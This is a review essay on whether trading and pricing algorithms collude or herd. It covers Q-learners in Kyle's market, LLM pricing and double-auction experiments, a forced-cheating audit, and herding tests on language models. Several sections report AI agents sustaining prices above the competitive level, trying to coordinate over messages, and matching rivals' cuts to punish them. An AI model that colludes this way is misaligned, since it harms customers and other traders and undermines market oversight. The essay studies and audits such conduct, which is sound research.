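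2. As random choices become rarer, both programs trade aggressively and the price follows the asset's value closely. This leaves little profit, and the Q-values of aggressive orders slowly fall.
3. Eventually, cautious orders have the higher Q-values in situations where the last price moved only moderately. When both programs trade cautiously, the next price also moves moderately, which brings them back to the same kind of situation. Profits are higher there, so the Q-values of cautious orders keep rising.
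4. After a large price movement, aggressive orders still have the highest Q-values. Each program therefore trades aggressively after a surprising price, which has the effect of a punishment.

To test this account, the researchers added an unexpected order to the market after learning had finished. An order about 0.25 percent as large as a speculator's typical order produced no response on average. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all set off similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker response in the period after. A price trigger would produce this pattern because the response depends on whether the price crosses a threshold, not on how far it moves past it. When the researchers forced one program to place an oversized order, it gained in that period at the other's expense, but both then traded aggressively and lost. When the researchers hid the previous price from the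 programs, the extra profit disappeared.

The mechanism needs a market with very little noise. With ξ at 500, the pair's combined order has a standard deviation of roughly 270 units. Price triggers predominated when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 3 units, or 1 percent of the combined order's, and had largely disappeared by about 20 units, or 7 percent. In Kyle's original market with two informed traders, this ratio is always about 71 percent because the traders scale their orders to the noise. This is why Dou and colleagues find that price triggers fail at every level of noise when the market maker prices efficiently.

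A price trigger therefore depends on a highly informative price, but makes that price a less accurate forecast. In the quiet market, anyone who knew that the programs moved prices 58 percent of the way could work back from $0.675 to the true value of $0.80. The arrangement survives because the inattentive investors never make that calculation. Traders who did would buy at $0.675 and push the price towards $0.80, taking the programs' profit and accidentally setting off the trigger.

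### Collusion through bad luck

When there was more noise, the programs still made extra profits, but for a different reason. Learning removed aggressive orders from the options they used, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. If noise traders happen to buy just when a program has placed a large buy order, the program pays a high price and may make a loss. The same coincidence costs much less on a small order.

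For example, suppose a cautious order always earns 4, while an aggressive one earns either 25 or −15 with equal chances, for an average of 5. The program starts with the correct estimates of 4 and 5, has a learning rate of 0.1, and considers only the immediate profit from each order. If the first aggressive order makes a loss, the estimate for aggressive orders drops to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−15) = 3. The program then chooses the cautious order, so it stops placing the aggressive orders whose results would correct the estimate. If the first aggressive order makes a gain instead, the estimate rises to 7, which is too high, but the program keeps placing aggressive orders and later losses bring the estimate down.

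So errors that make an action look too good correct themselves, while errors that make it look too bad tend to last. An occasional random choice can lead the program back to an underrated action, but once the program uses it regularly again, another run of bad luck can make the program drop it. After random choices stop, the program never returns to an action it drops. A lower learning rate reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. At 0.01, the rate Dou and colleagues used, it would take six losses in a row to push the estimated value of the aggressive order below that of the cautious one in this example, and such a run is almost certain to happen over millions of periods. In an earlier version of their paper, raising the learning rate increased both the bias and collusive profits.

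Each program behaves as if it disliked risk, although nobody gave it that preference. Both therefore under-react to their information, and each one's caution leaves a better price for the other. Either could earn more by trading more aggressively. When the researchers forced one program to do so, it made a larger profit and the other lost money. Afterwards, the other program did not punish it and traded as before, and the first went straight back to its cautious order.

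| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Response to one oversized order | Both trade aggressively in the next period | None |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of valuing later profits more | More collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of adding traders | Less collusion, beyond about four | Less collusion |

Noise weakens one mechanism and strengthens the other, so extra profits were highest in very quiet and very noisy markets and lower in between. The source of the profits also changed with the noise level. At a noise level of 100, the two programs made 108 in profit, 88 of it lost by the inattentive investors and 20 by the noise traders.

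Other researchers have found similar caution in Q-learners. Hao Yang, a finance researcher, listed several cases when he discussed the work of Dou and colleagues at a workshop held by the business school IESE. In one, Q-learning market makers failed to undercut one another's prices. In another, from his own research, Q-learning speculators were less likely to attack a currency. Over-pruning is therefore probably a general weakness of Q-learning.

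### Does it deserve the name, and would it happen in practice?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the paper's use of the word "collude". He points out that to collude is to make a secret agreement, yet the Wharton paper's abstract says that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent. He counts 322 uses of variants of the word in 44 pages.

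Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to make a quick gain at the others' expense. Goldstein, one of the three co-authors, defends this definition in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026). He argues that regulators look for communication or intent because they believe people can rarely collude without them, and that this reasoning may fail for algorithms that reach the same outcome by learning from past results. The harm to other traders and to the price is similar under both mechanisms.

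This is a good reason to study both mechanisms, but not to give them the same name. Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning might not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term. They also warn that limiting the programs' memory or complexity could prevent price triggers but make over-pruning worse, so a regulator who treated every case as a cartel might choose the wrong remedy.

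Yang questions whether this is realistic: whether anyone trains a trading program for so long, whether there is enough data, and whether market conditions stay stable during training. His doubts are reasonable, since at one trade per second, 20 million periods would take about 230 days and 50 billion would take nearly 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms already train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Newer methods are also faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work by Frick in which a more modern algorithm reached prices above the competitive level with much less training than standard Q-learning.

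Training in a simulator solves the problem of time, but the behaviour may not carry over. Goldstein argues that the results are credible for real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, can't tell an experiment from a real market. But market conditions can still differ from those in the experiment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* reports a study in which collusion broke down when researchers moved trained pricing programs from their training environment to the market. It also notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

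The speculators in the main experiments also ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but isn't necessary. They expect traders to avoid adopting a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would shrink. That might hold for a few firms that watch one another closely, but it is less convincing where a newcomer can profit from a better algorithm before anyone else adopts it.

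### In a thin market with a closing date

Price-trigger collusion looks unlikely in a thinly traded prediction market, where a single uninformed order can noticeably move the price. Temporary price movements on Polymarket are about as large as lasting ones, which is already far more noise than the trigger could work with in the simulations.

A closing date is less of an obstacle to collusion in a series of markets, such as Polymarket's Up-Down markets. Every asset in the experiment by Dou and colleagues expired after one period, and the programs colluded because a new asset always followed. But even if a series opened a new market every five minutes, 20 million rounds would take about 190 years, so the programs would have to learn the strategy in a simulator first.

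Over-pruning is the more plausible risk, and prediction markets could make it worse. The simulated speculators knew exactly what each asset would pay, but in a prediction market even a trader who has the probability exactly right often loses. Someone who buys at $0.70 when the true chance is 80 percent makes ten cents a contract on average, but loses 70 cents one time in five. A program that learns from its settled profits could treat those losses as evidence of a bad strategy and stop placing large orders, even with no noise traders present. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

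How under-reaction affects profits depends on how the market works. In an order book, cautious programs could make money together at the expense of other traders, as they did in the simulations. In an LMSR market, traders lower their combined expected profit if they stop before the price reaches the probability they agree on, so caution is a mistake.

The operator of an LMSR agent could correct this mistake. The pricing formula is public, so after each question settles, the agent can calculate what a larger or smaller final trade would have earned and update its estimates for those trades as well as the one it made. It would then keep learning about large orders even after an unlucky loss. The calculation is less certain for earlier trades, because other traders might have responded differently to a different price.

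## Do language-model agents collude, or only look as if they do?

Q-learners need millions of rounds of practice before they hold back from competing, but a language model can trade without any practice as soon as someone writes it a prompt. If prompted models held back too, the slow training of Q-learners would do little to protect a market. In experiments since 2024, language models have often charged more than competing firms would. But tacit collusion depends on how the agents would respond if one of them undercut the others, and most of these experiments measured only prices and profits, which can't show that response.

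### High prices from a plain prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave language models the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. In their version, each product costs 1.00 to make, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. A separate GPT-4 agent set prices for each of the two firms. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, plus the plans it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

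The researchers ran 21 sessions of 300 periods with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermines profitability, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the reminder about profit, prices were higher still, and the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. A user could choose either wording without expecting it to affect prices. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) also got different outcomes when they wrote the prompt in English and in Portuguese.

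The effect persisted with better models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit reminder. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers also found similar behaviour in repeated first-price auctions, where two bidders who value an item equally can both profit by bidding low.

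To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences of plans that the GPT-4 agents had written. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound sessions to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which raised its next price by 0.04 on average. That increase is small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92, but it shows that the written plans affected the price. They also found that when a rival had charged 0.10 more in the previous period, a firm charged about 0.01 more under the profit reminder and 0.002 more under the undercutting reminder. They read this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

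They use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, for any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. Their agents colluded by that definition, but it is less clear whether any agent enforced the high prices. An agent can avoid a price war that its rival would never have started, and prices can move together without any threat. In this game, even a firm that cares only about the current period should cut its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit its rival cuts.

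Habit also explains the result of one robustness check at least as well as strategy does. When the prompt told agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.68. A cartel should weaken when its members care less about the future, although the instruction was vague about how much less.

### Sellers who can talk, and agents with the same instructions

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a market closer to an exchange. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, posted bids and asking prices over 30 rounds. Each could trade one lot of metal per round, worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer. In some sessions, the sellers could send one another a message each round.

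The table gives averages over each set of sessions. Dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin gives roughly the number of trades, out of a possible 150.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not talk | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Could talk | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Could talk, with a warning about oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
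| Could talk, under pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |

Sellers who could talk to each other kept their asking prices higher and closer together. A second language model also rated their private reasoning as showing more intent to coordinate. But they earned less, because buyers refused many of their offers. With ten sessions in each condition, the uncertainty ranges overlap for both price and profit.

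The $90 that Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price is also open to question. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade, so $90 splits the gains evenly but isn't the only competitive price. Trades at $96 could reflect hard bargaining rather than collusion. The chief executive's message told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission them if margins were poor, which gave even a seller acting alone a reason to hold out for more. The experiment is good evidence that sellers try to coordinate when they have a channel for it, but weaker evidence that they can run a profitable cartel.

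Agents can also coordinate without messages if they work from the same instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two agents set prices under the same strategic instructions. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read the full records and rewrote the instructions. The agents charged more than the competitive price even before any rewriting. After three rounds, their prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit, but total profit had not changed significantly. The revised instructions were to keep a stable discount relative to the other firm, avoid identical prices and look for the limits of the market. These instructions also worked in markets with different demand.

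Tian forbade the rewriting model from using the instructions to pass secrets, but two firms that follow the same advice about relative prices already have a common plan. Something similar could happen in a prediction market if many customers rented an agent from a supplier that tuned the agent's prompt for profit. The experiment didn't test what would happen to an agent that abandoned the plan.

### What weakens the effect

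In most of these experiments the agents were alike. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using DeepSeek-R1 models in a similar pricing game. They set an agent's patience by telling it in the prompt how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
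| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Cartel theory predicts much of this, since collusion needs patient members who can notice cheating. Other results are harder to explain. Three agents raised prices further than two, so adding one competitor may not lower prices. A large model paired with a small one did almost as well as two models of equal size, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed.

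A busy prediction market has most of the features that lowered prices here. Anyone can join, traders have different information, and they run different programs. A neglected market is less reassuring when two or three copies of one model, reading the same news, do most of the trading.

Keppo and colleagues chose to measure outcomes, not the reasons for them. They argue that high prices hurt customers however they arise, and that nobody can yet read a model's reasoning well enough to identify the cause. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause, which their results don't identify. A Q-learner that undercuts will lower the average price whether the language model it competes with was enforcing a cartel or just tended to set high prices.

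### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu looked for the cause by making agents cheat. They ran four kinds of test on agents in the pricing game and in Kyle's trading market.

In the main test, the researchers copy a running market, including the agents' histories and notes. They force one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, then let both versions continue. Both use the same random numbers, including those that select a language model's words, so any later difference should come from the forced move. When the researchers copied markets without forcing a move, open-weight models gave the same answer in both versions 94 to 98 percent of the time. Models accessed through OpenAI's service did so only 23 to 45 percent of the time, which makes their results noisier but doesn't bias them.

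Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the researchers force one to cut its price by 10 percent, to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, its response is 1, because it has matched the whole cut. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0. The demand formula gives the cheating firm's earnings, assuming 100 potential customers and a return to 1.81 after one period. Without cheating, the firm would earn 32.8 per period.

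| Rival's price in the next period | Response | Cheat's profit, first period | Cheat's profit, second period | Gain or loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (ignores the cut) | 0 | 36.7 | 32.8 | +3.9 |
| 1.73 (maximises current profit) | 0.43 | 36.7 | 28.6 | −0.3 |
| 1.63 (matches the cut) | 1 | 36.7 | 23.0 | −5.9 |

When a rival matches a price cut, an otherwise profitable cut becomes a loss. But the cut is also unprofitable against a rival that only maximises its current profit, without trying to punish anyone. An unprofitable cut is therefore poor evidence of enforcement by itself, and Tran and Yu also require the rival to respond more than a firm maximising current profit would.

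The second kind of test uses a placebo, an agent that cannot be colluding because it trades alone or is told to consider only the current period. One such test separated the effect of a real rival from the effect of mentioning one. A lone Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, placed larger orders when warned in its prompt that others might know the asset's value. Adding an actual rival made no clear difference.

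A third test is to change the scale. If every amount of money in the pricing game is multiplied by ten, a strategic agent should charge ten times as much, whether it competes or colludes. An agent that still adds 0.50 to its cost is applying a fixed markup instead of responding to the game's incentives.

Finally, the researchers ran the audit on agents known to punish, to check that it would detect them. It detected Q-learners in the pricing game and language models told to retaliate. It also detected traders given the same instruction, but only if they could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total, as in Kyle's market, noise kept setting off false alarms, and their response to real cheating was too small to distinguish from zero. A negative result in that version of the market is therefore weak evidence that agents don't punish.

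### How one habit can look like competition or a cartel

Changes of scale explain many of the trading results. In Kyle's market, informed traders should order twice as much when the volume of noise trading doubles. Let s be the ratio of noise trading volume to the variation in the asset's value. For each unit of value, two competing traders should each order 0.71s, and two cartel members should each order 0.53s. Tran and Yu place the pair's combined order on an index that is 0 under competition and 1 under a cartel.

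Now suppose that each trader always orders b per unit of value, however much noise there is. The pair orders 2b in total, compared with 1.41s under competition and 1.06s under a cartel, so the index is

(1.41s − 2b) / (1.41s − 1.06s) = 4(1 − 1.41b/s).

The index rises with s although the traders never change what they do. Qwen3-8B behaved almost exactly like this.

| Noise volume, s | Competitive order | Cartel order | Index for a fixed order of 0.88 | Index for two Qwen3-8B agents |
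|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (thin market) | 0.35 | 0.27 | −6.0 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| 2 (deep market) | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The agents' trading looked like reckless competition in the thin market and like a cartel in the deep one, so a researcher who ran only one of them would be misled. Telling the model how the market maker set prices barely helped, but models that reasoned before answering did adjust their orders to the noise.

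The same thing could happen in an LMSR market, where the number b in the pricing formula sets how many shares it takes to move the price. Suppose an agent believes that an event has a 60 percent chance and always buys 40.5 shares. If b is 100, the purchase moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60, which matches the agent's belief. If b is 1,000, the price only reaches 0.51, and the agent seems to be holding back. If b is 10, the price rises to 0.98. Anyone who suspects trading agents of collusion should first check whether their order sizes respond to market depth at all.

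Two traders can also trade like a cartel without intending to cooperate, if each overestimates how much the other will order. An insider trading alone orders 1/(2λ) per unit of value, where λ is the price impact. If each of two traders expects the other to order that much, its own best order is 1/(4λ), which is exactly a cartel member's share.

The same reasoning would lead a trader with two rivals to order nothing. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, traded about half as much against either one or two rivals as it did alone, which suggests it was following a cruder rule for sharing a market.

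### What training teaches

In the pricing game, Q-learners again punished cheating. When one was forced to cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the one that had cut first lost money. The Q-learners also cut prices after a forced increase, so they were punishing any departure from the usual price, not just undercutting.

In the trading market, Q-learners' orders were 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when one was forced to cheat, its rival didn't react, and the cheater gained almost a quarter of a period's competitive profit. Q-learners that ignored future profits, and so couldn't be deterred by later punishment, restrained their orders even more. The restraint came from the over-pruning bias that Dou and colleagues had identified, and it disappeared once the researchers updated the scores of every possible order after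 each round. When noise was very low, rivals did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

Tran and Yu then trained small language models with reinforcement learning, starting with self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself. Qwen3-0.6B learned to price 0.50 above cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47, and ignored its rival. When all amounts were ten times larger, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. In a deep trading market, the model learned to set its order size equal to the asset value stated in the prompt. These orders happened to earn as much as a cartel would, but the model placed the same orders when trading alone, and its copies never responded to cheating.

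Training against a fixed program gave different results. One program played tit-for-tat, copying whatever price the model had charged in the previous period. Undercutting it earned the model more in one period but less in the next, so the model learned to keep its price high. When two copies of this model competed, both charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Each copy behaved as if the other would retaliate against a price cut, but when the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other did not respond, and the cut was profitable.

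Another program normally charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half the periods. Only a price war would stop the cuts. The model had to charge at least 0.10 less than both the competitive price and the program's reduced price, which lowered its profit for one period but prevented cuts for the next ten. The model never learned to do this. It learned to match each cut, which was immediately profitable because the program went back to the monopoly price anyway.

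Tran and Yu repeated this training nine times with different random seeds and paired each trained model with a copy of itself:

- In seven of the nine pairs, both copies held prices well above the competitive level, usually at 2.00.
- Four of those seven enforced the high price. A 10 percent cut met a full match and lost money, though only narrowly in two cases.
- In the other three, the copies passed the low price back and forth. The cheat was the cheaper firm in every other period and came out ahead.
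- Two pairs fell into price wars and ended up at or below cost.

Four pairs enforced their prices and the copies trained against tit-for-tat did not, yet both groups had nearly the same prices and profits. A regression like the one in the GPT-4 study couldn't distinguish the two groups, because the prices rarely changed. The enforcement was also weak. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so cuts of up to 5 percent usually raised profits even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 percent lowered profits. Four out of nine is a rough estimate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

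The models learned to take advantage of a careless rival, and although nobody had intended to train them to collude, this behavior sometimes supported a cartel when a model faced a copy of itself. Two firms that rented the same trading agent could create that situation by accident if each agent could see the other's price.

Lack of practice explains the missing price wars more simply than reluctance to fight does. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, and each model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war and let the models learn from it, every model trained this way adopted the tactic, though most used it only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the tactic in 49 of 50 runs, but they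 had thirty times as much practice.

### What prompted models do

Without instructions to punish, no language model did so in the trading market. Tran and Yu ran 140 tests and found a statistically significant response from the rival in two, about as many as chance would produce. Many of those tests hid individual orders, so they could easily have missed a weak response. The stronger evidence is that there was no punishment in any of the 24 tests where traders could see each other's orders. Prompted traders mostly earned no more than competitive profits, so they had no collusive profits to protect. GPT-5.5, the most capable model in the trading tests, placed almost exactly the competitive order whether it had no rival, one or two.

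Letting traders talk made little difference. When Qwen3-8B traders could send one message per period, about four in five messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded to cheating. Sellers in the double auction also found it easier to talk about cooperating than to profit from it.

In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 was the exception. Tran and Yu gave it the prompt with the profit reminder and the note files that Fish and colleagues had used. When one agent was forced to cut its price by 10 percent, its rival matched the cut in full, with a response of 1.01. A firm maximising current profit would have had a response of 0.37, and a version of GPT-5.2 that optimised only for the current period had one of 0.45. GPT-5.2's written plans describe the matching explicitly, and one includes the instruction "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Like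 a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, this leaves the competitor little to gain from a discount.

Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. In one, both firms settled at $1.81, which GPT-5.2 described in its notes as a "stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". The researchers rebuilt both sessions and forced six more price cuts in each, and the rival matched every cut. Of the other six sessions, one settled above the monopoly price, two settled at low prices, one ended with very different prices for the two firms, and two ended while prices were still changing.

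Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, with an uncertainty range of 0.87 to 1.41. This is consistent with the average of 1.22 that Fish and colleagues found in 21 runs with the same model. They also measured profit after 250 periods, which gave prices longer to settle. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that GPT-5.2 sometimes colludes on prices, even by the strict definition, but not that it does so reliably.

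The evidence of collusion is weaker for other models. Several open-weight models charged high prices in the pricing game, but for most of them the level changed when the researchers multiplied the currency by ten. Some wrote about price wars in up to 16 percent of their responses but never waged one. The regression on a rival's previous price can also wrongly suggest collusion. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, told to care only about the current period, produced a coefficient of 0.21, twice GPT-4's, although it priced close to the competitive level and didn't punish cuts. This weakens the statistical evidence that GPT-4 colluded, but doesn't rule it out, since nobody ran the audit on GPT-4.

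### From two simulated markets to a real one

Tran and Yu trained only small models, briefly and against a single opponent. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find strategies that these never tried. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, the one prompted model that punished cheating, only in pricing and not in trading. They tested GPT-5.5 only in trading, at a low reasoning setting, and they tested no leading model from any other developer.

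The trading market may make punishment unusually difficult because it normally hides individual orders. A prediction market's order book is public, which makes it more like the pricing game, where GPT-5.2 did match its rival's price cuts. The absence of punishment in the trading tests is therefore weak evidence that agents on Polymarket or Kalshi wouldn't punish each other. The forced move also lasted only one period, so the audit could miss an agent that tolerates a single lapse but retaliates against repeated ones.

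No agent in these experiments traded in a real market. Tran and Yu warn against reading their results as proof that language models cannot collude or that existing trading systems are safe. Their audit also requires a copy of the market and all its traders, which an outsider with only trading records doesn't have. A company that runs its own forecasting agents could build such a copy, let the agents trade a long series of event contracts in a simulated order book, force one to bid closer to its true estimate, and see whether the others retaliate.

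## Do AI traders follow the crowd instead of their own information?

Unlike collusion, herding doesn't require traders to meet repeatedly or threaten each other with punishment, so the obstacles that make a cartel hard to run in a prediction market don't prevent herding. In some markets, herding is also a trader's most profitable strategy.

### How a cascade starts

In 1992, Banerjee published a theory of herding, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch separately published another, calling the result an informational cascade. Suppose the odds of an event start even, and anyone can buy or sell one contract on it at a fixed price of $0.50. Traders arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and sees what earlier traders did but not their signals. A positive signal multiplies the odds of the event by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a negative one divides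 them by the same amount.

The first trader has a positive signal, puts the probability at 0.70 and buys. The second also has a positive signal and buys. A negative signal would have returned the second trader's estimate to 0.50 and left it indifferent, and the example assumes that an indifferent trader follows its own signal. The third trader can therefore infer that both signals were positive, which makes the odds 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.845. Its own signal is negative, which lowers the probability to 0.70, but it still expects to make 20 cents by buying at $0.50.

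The trader would also have bought with a positive signal, so its purchase reveals nothing about its signal, just as Carol's choice revealed nothing in the earlier example. Every later trader therefore buys too.

No trader in this example makes a mistake, yet nearly all of the group's evidence goes unused. Each successive pair of traders has a 58 percent chance of agreeing, which starts a cascade, so one almost certainly begins within the first ten traders. The cascade goes in the wrong direction 15.5 percent of the time, however many traders join it, whereas someone who could pool a hundred of their signals would almost never be wrong.

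### What a moving price changes

Now let the price rise to $0.845 after the two purchases, so that it reflects what they revealed.

| Third trader's signal | Its probability for the event | At a fixed price of $0.50 | At a price of $0.845 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.93 | Buys | Buys |
| Negative | 0.70 | Buys | Sells |

When the price equals the probability implied by past trades, a trader who follows the crowd pays for everything the crowd knew. A positive signal puts a trader's estimate above the price and a negative one puts it below, however long the run of purchases has been. The trader with the negative signal therefore sells, and the next trader can tell which signal it had. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) is built around this argument.

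Herding returns in their model when the price moves too little, which happens if the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news to trade on. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance of news, and that when there is news, 95 percent of traders have a signal about it. The market maker assumes that most purchases are noise, so two of them raise the price only to $0.58. A trader with a signal knows there is news, so it treats the two purchases as much stronger evidence than the market maker does. Even if its own signal is negative, it values the asset at $0.69, so it buys. The herd can break up because the market maker keeps adjusting the price, which may reach a level where traders act on their private signals again.

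Whether traders herd in an LMSR market depends on how far each can move the price. If each trader moves the price to its own probability, the first moves it to 0.70, the second to 0.845 and the third, which has a negative signal, back to 0.70. No information is lost. But suppose b is 1,000 and each trader can afford only 40 shares. The first two purchases then move the price to just 0.52, so the third trader buys despite its negative signal. About twenty traders in a row would buy regardless of their signals before the price reached 0.70 and a negative signal became a reason to sell. A sponsor who picks a large b to keep the price steady and fills the market with small accounts therefore makes herding more likely.

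### Language models in a herding experiment

Cipriani and Guarino tested this theory in 2009 on 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), a Federal Reserve study first issued in 2025, repeated their experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Groups of eight traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. The price opened at 50, and participants received signals about the asset's value that were right 70 percent of the time. In each round, all participants said what they would do with a positive signal and with a negative one, and a computer then picked one of them to trade. Participants who chose the same trade for both signals were in a cascade.

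The market maker's price moved fully in one version and sluggishly in another, as in the example with uncertain news. In a third version it stayed at 50. Finance professionals took part only in the first two.

| | Price moves fully | Price moves sluggishly | Price fixed at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models follow their own signal | 61% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Professionals follow their own signal | 46% | 51% | – |
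| Models make the same trade on either signal | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Professionals make the same trade on either signal | 19% | 12% | – |
| Share of models' decisions where herding was the best choice | 0% | 37% | 38% |

Most of the remaining decisions were to trade on one signal but not the other, such as buying on a positive signal and doing nothing on a negative one. The professionals also fairly often chose not to trade on either signal, which the models almost never did.

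Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders might herd less than people and so cause fewer bubbles. The models did follow the crowd less, but mainly because they ignored the earlier trades. They tended to value the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 after a positive signal and 30 after a negative one. While the price is between 30 and 70, such an agent buys on good news and sells on bad news, which looks like independent judgment. The sluggish and fixed prices stayed close to 50, so the agents nearly always followed their signals there. Once a freely moving price passes 70, the same agent sells whatever its signal. Every cascade among the models in the main experiment went against the crowd in this way.

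The reasons the models gave fit this account. Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify them. The models valued the asset from the signal alone in about 63 percent of cases and mentioned earlier trades or the market trend in only 10 to 24 percent. Llama 3 was the exception. It rarely reasoned from its signal alone, and it followed its signal 98 percent of the time even when the price moved freely. One Llama agent with a negative signal chose to sell at 84.48 because it suspected the price was too high. Selling is also the right choice for the third trader in the example above.

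Trading against the crowd hides information just as herding does. In a market made up only of agents that value the asset at 70 or 30, everyone would sell at 84.5, so the price could never rise above that level. It would never reflect more than two traders' evidence, the same limit as in a cascade. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 rounds of trading and found that prices approached the true value faster with AI traders than with humans. But they assumed the same mix of decisions throughout, although the models traded against the crowd precisely when the price had moved a long way. The simulation therefore probably overstates how well the models perform.

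Ignoring the crowd also reduced the models' profits. When the price moved slowly, their expected profit averaged 3.8 per trade. Hansen and Lee then added a line to the prompt that told the agents whenever herding was the best choice. The agents herded in 47 percent of their decisions, and their expected profit rose to 15.0, though Nova Pro still never herded. This shows that most of the models will herd when told to, but it is little evidence of whether they could work out when to herd themselves. The models still hardly ever herded when the researchers made other changes, such as raising the stakes, running longer sessions or asking them to act like a human driven by greed and fear.

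The colour of the signals mattered much more. The original experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, only 51 percent of decisions in the sluggish market followed the signal, compared with 99 percent when green meant good. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, while Claude 3.7 performed well.

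### Thirteen models and forty-eight songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment, which had 168,480 agents running on 13 models recommend songs. It adapted the design of Music Lab, a 2006 study in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs and showed some of them how often others had downloaded each one.

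The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For every model, 1,440 agents did this without knowing other agents' choices. The rest worked in 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each. In eight of these worlds, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In the other eight, they also saw these counts, but with the most recommended songs listed first.

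Visible counts changed what every model recommended. Hashemi and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when each song's share of recommendations matches its share among the independent agents. The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when the titles were in random order, and about four times when popular songs came first. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, diverged more than eight times as far.

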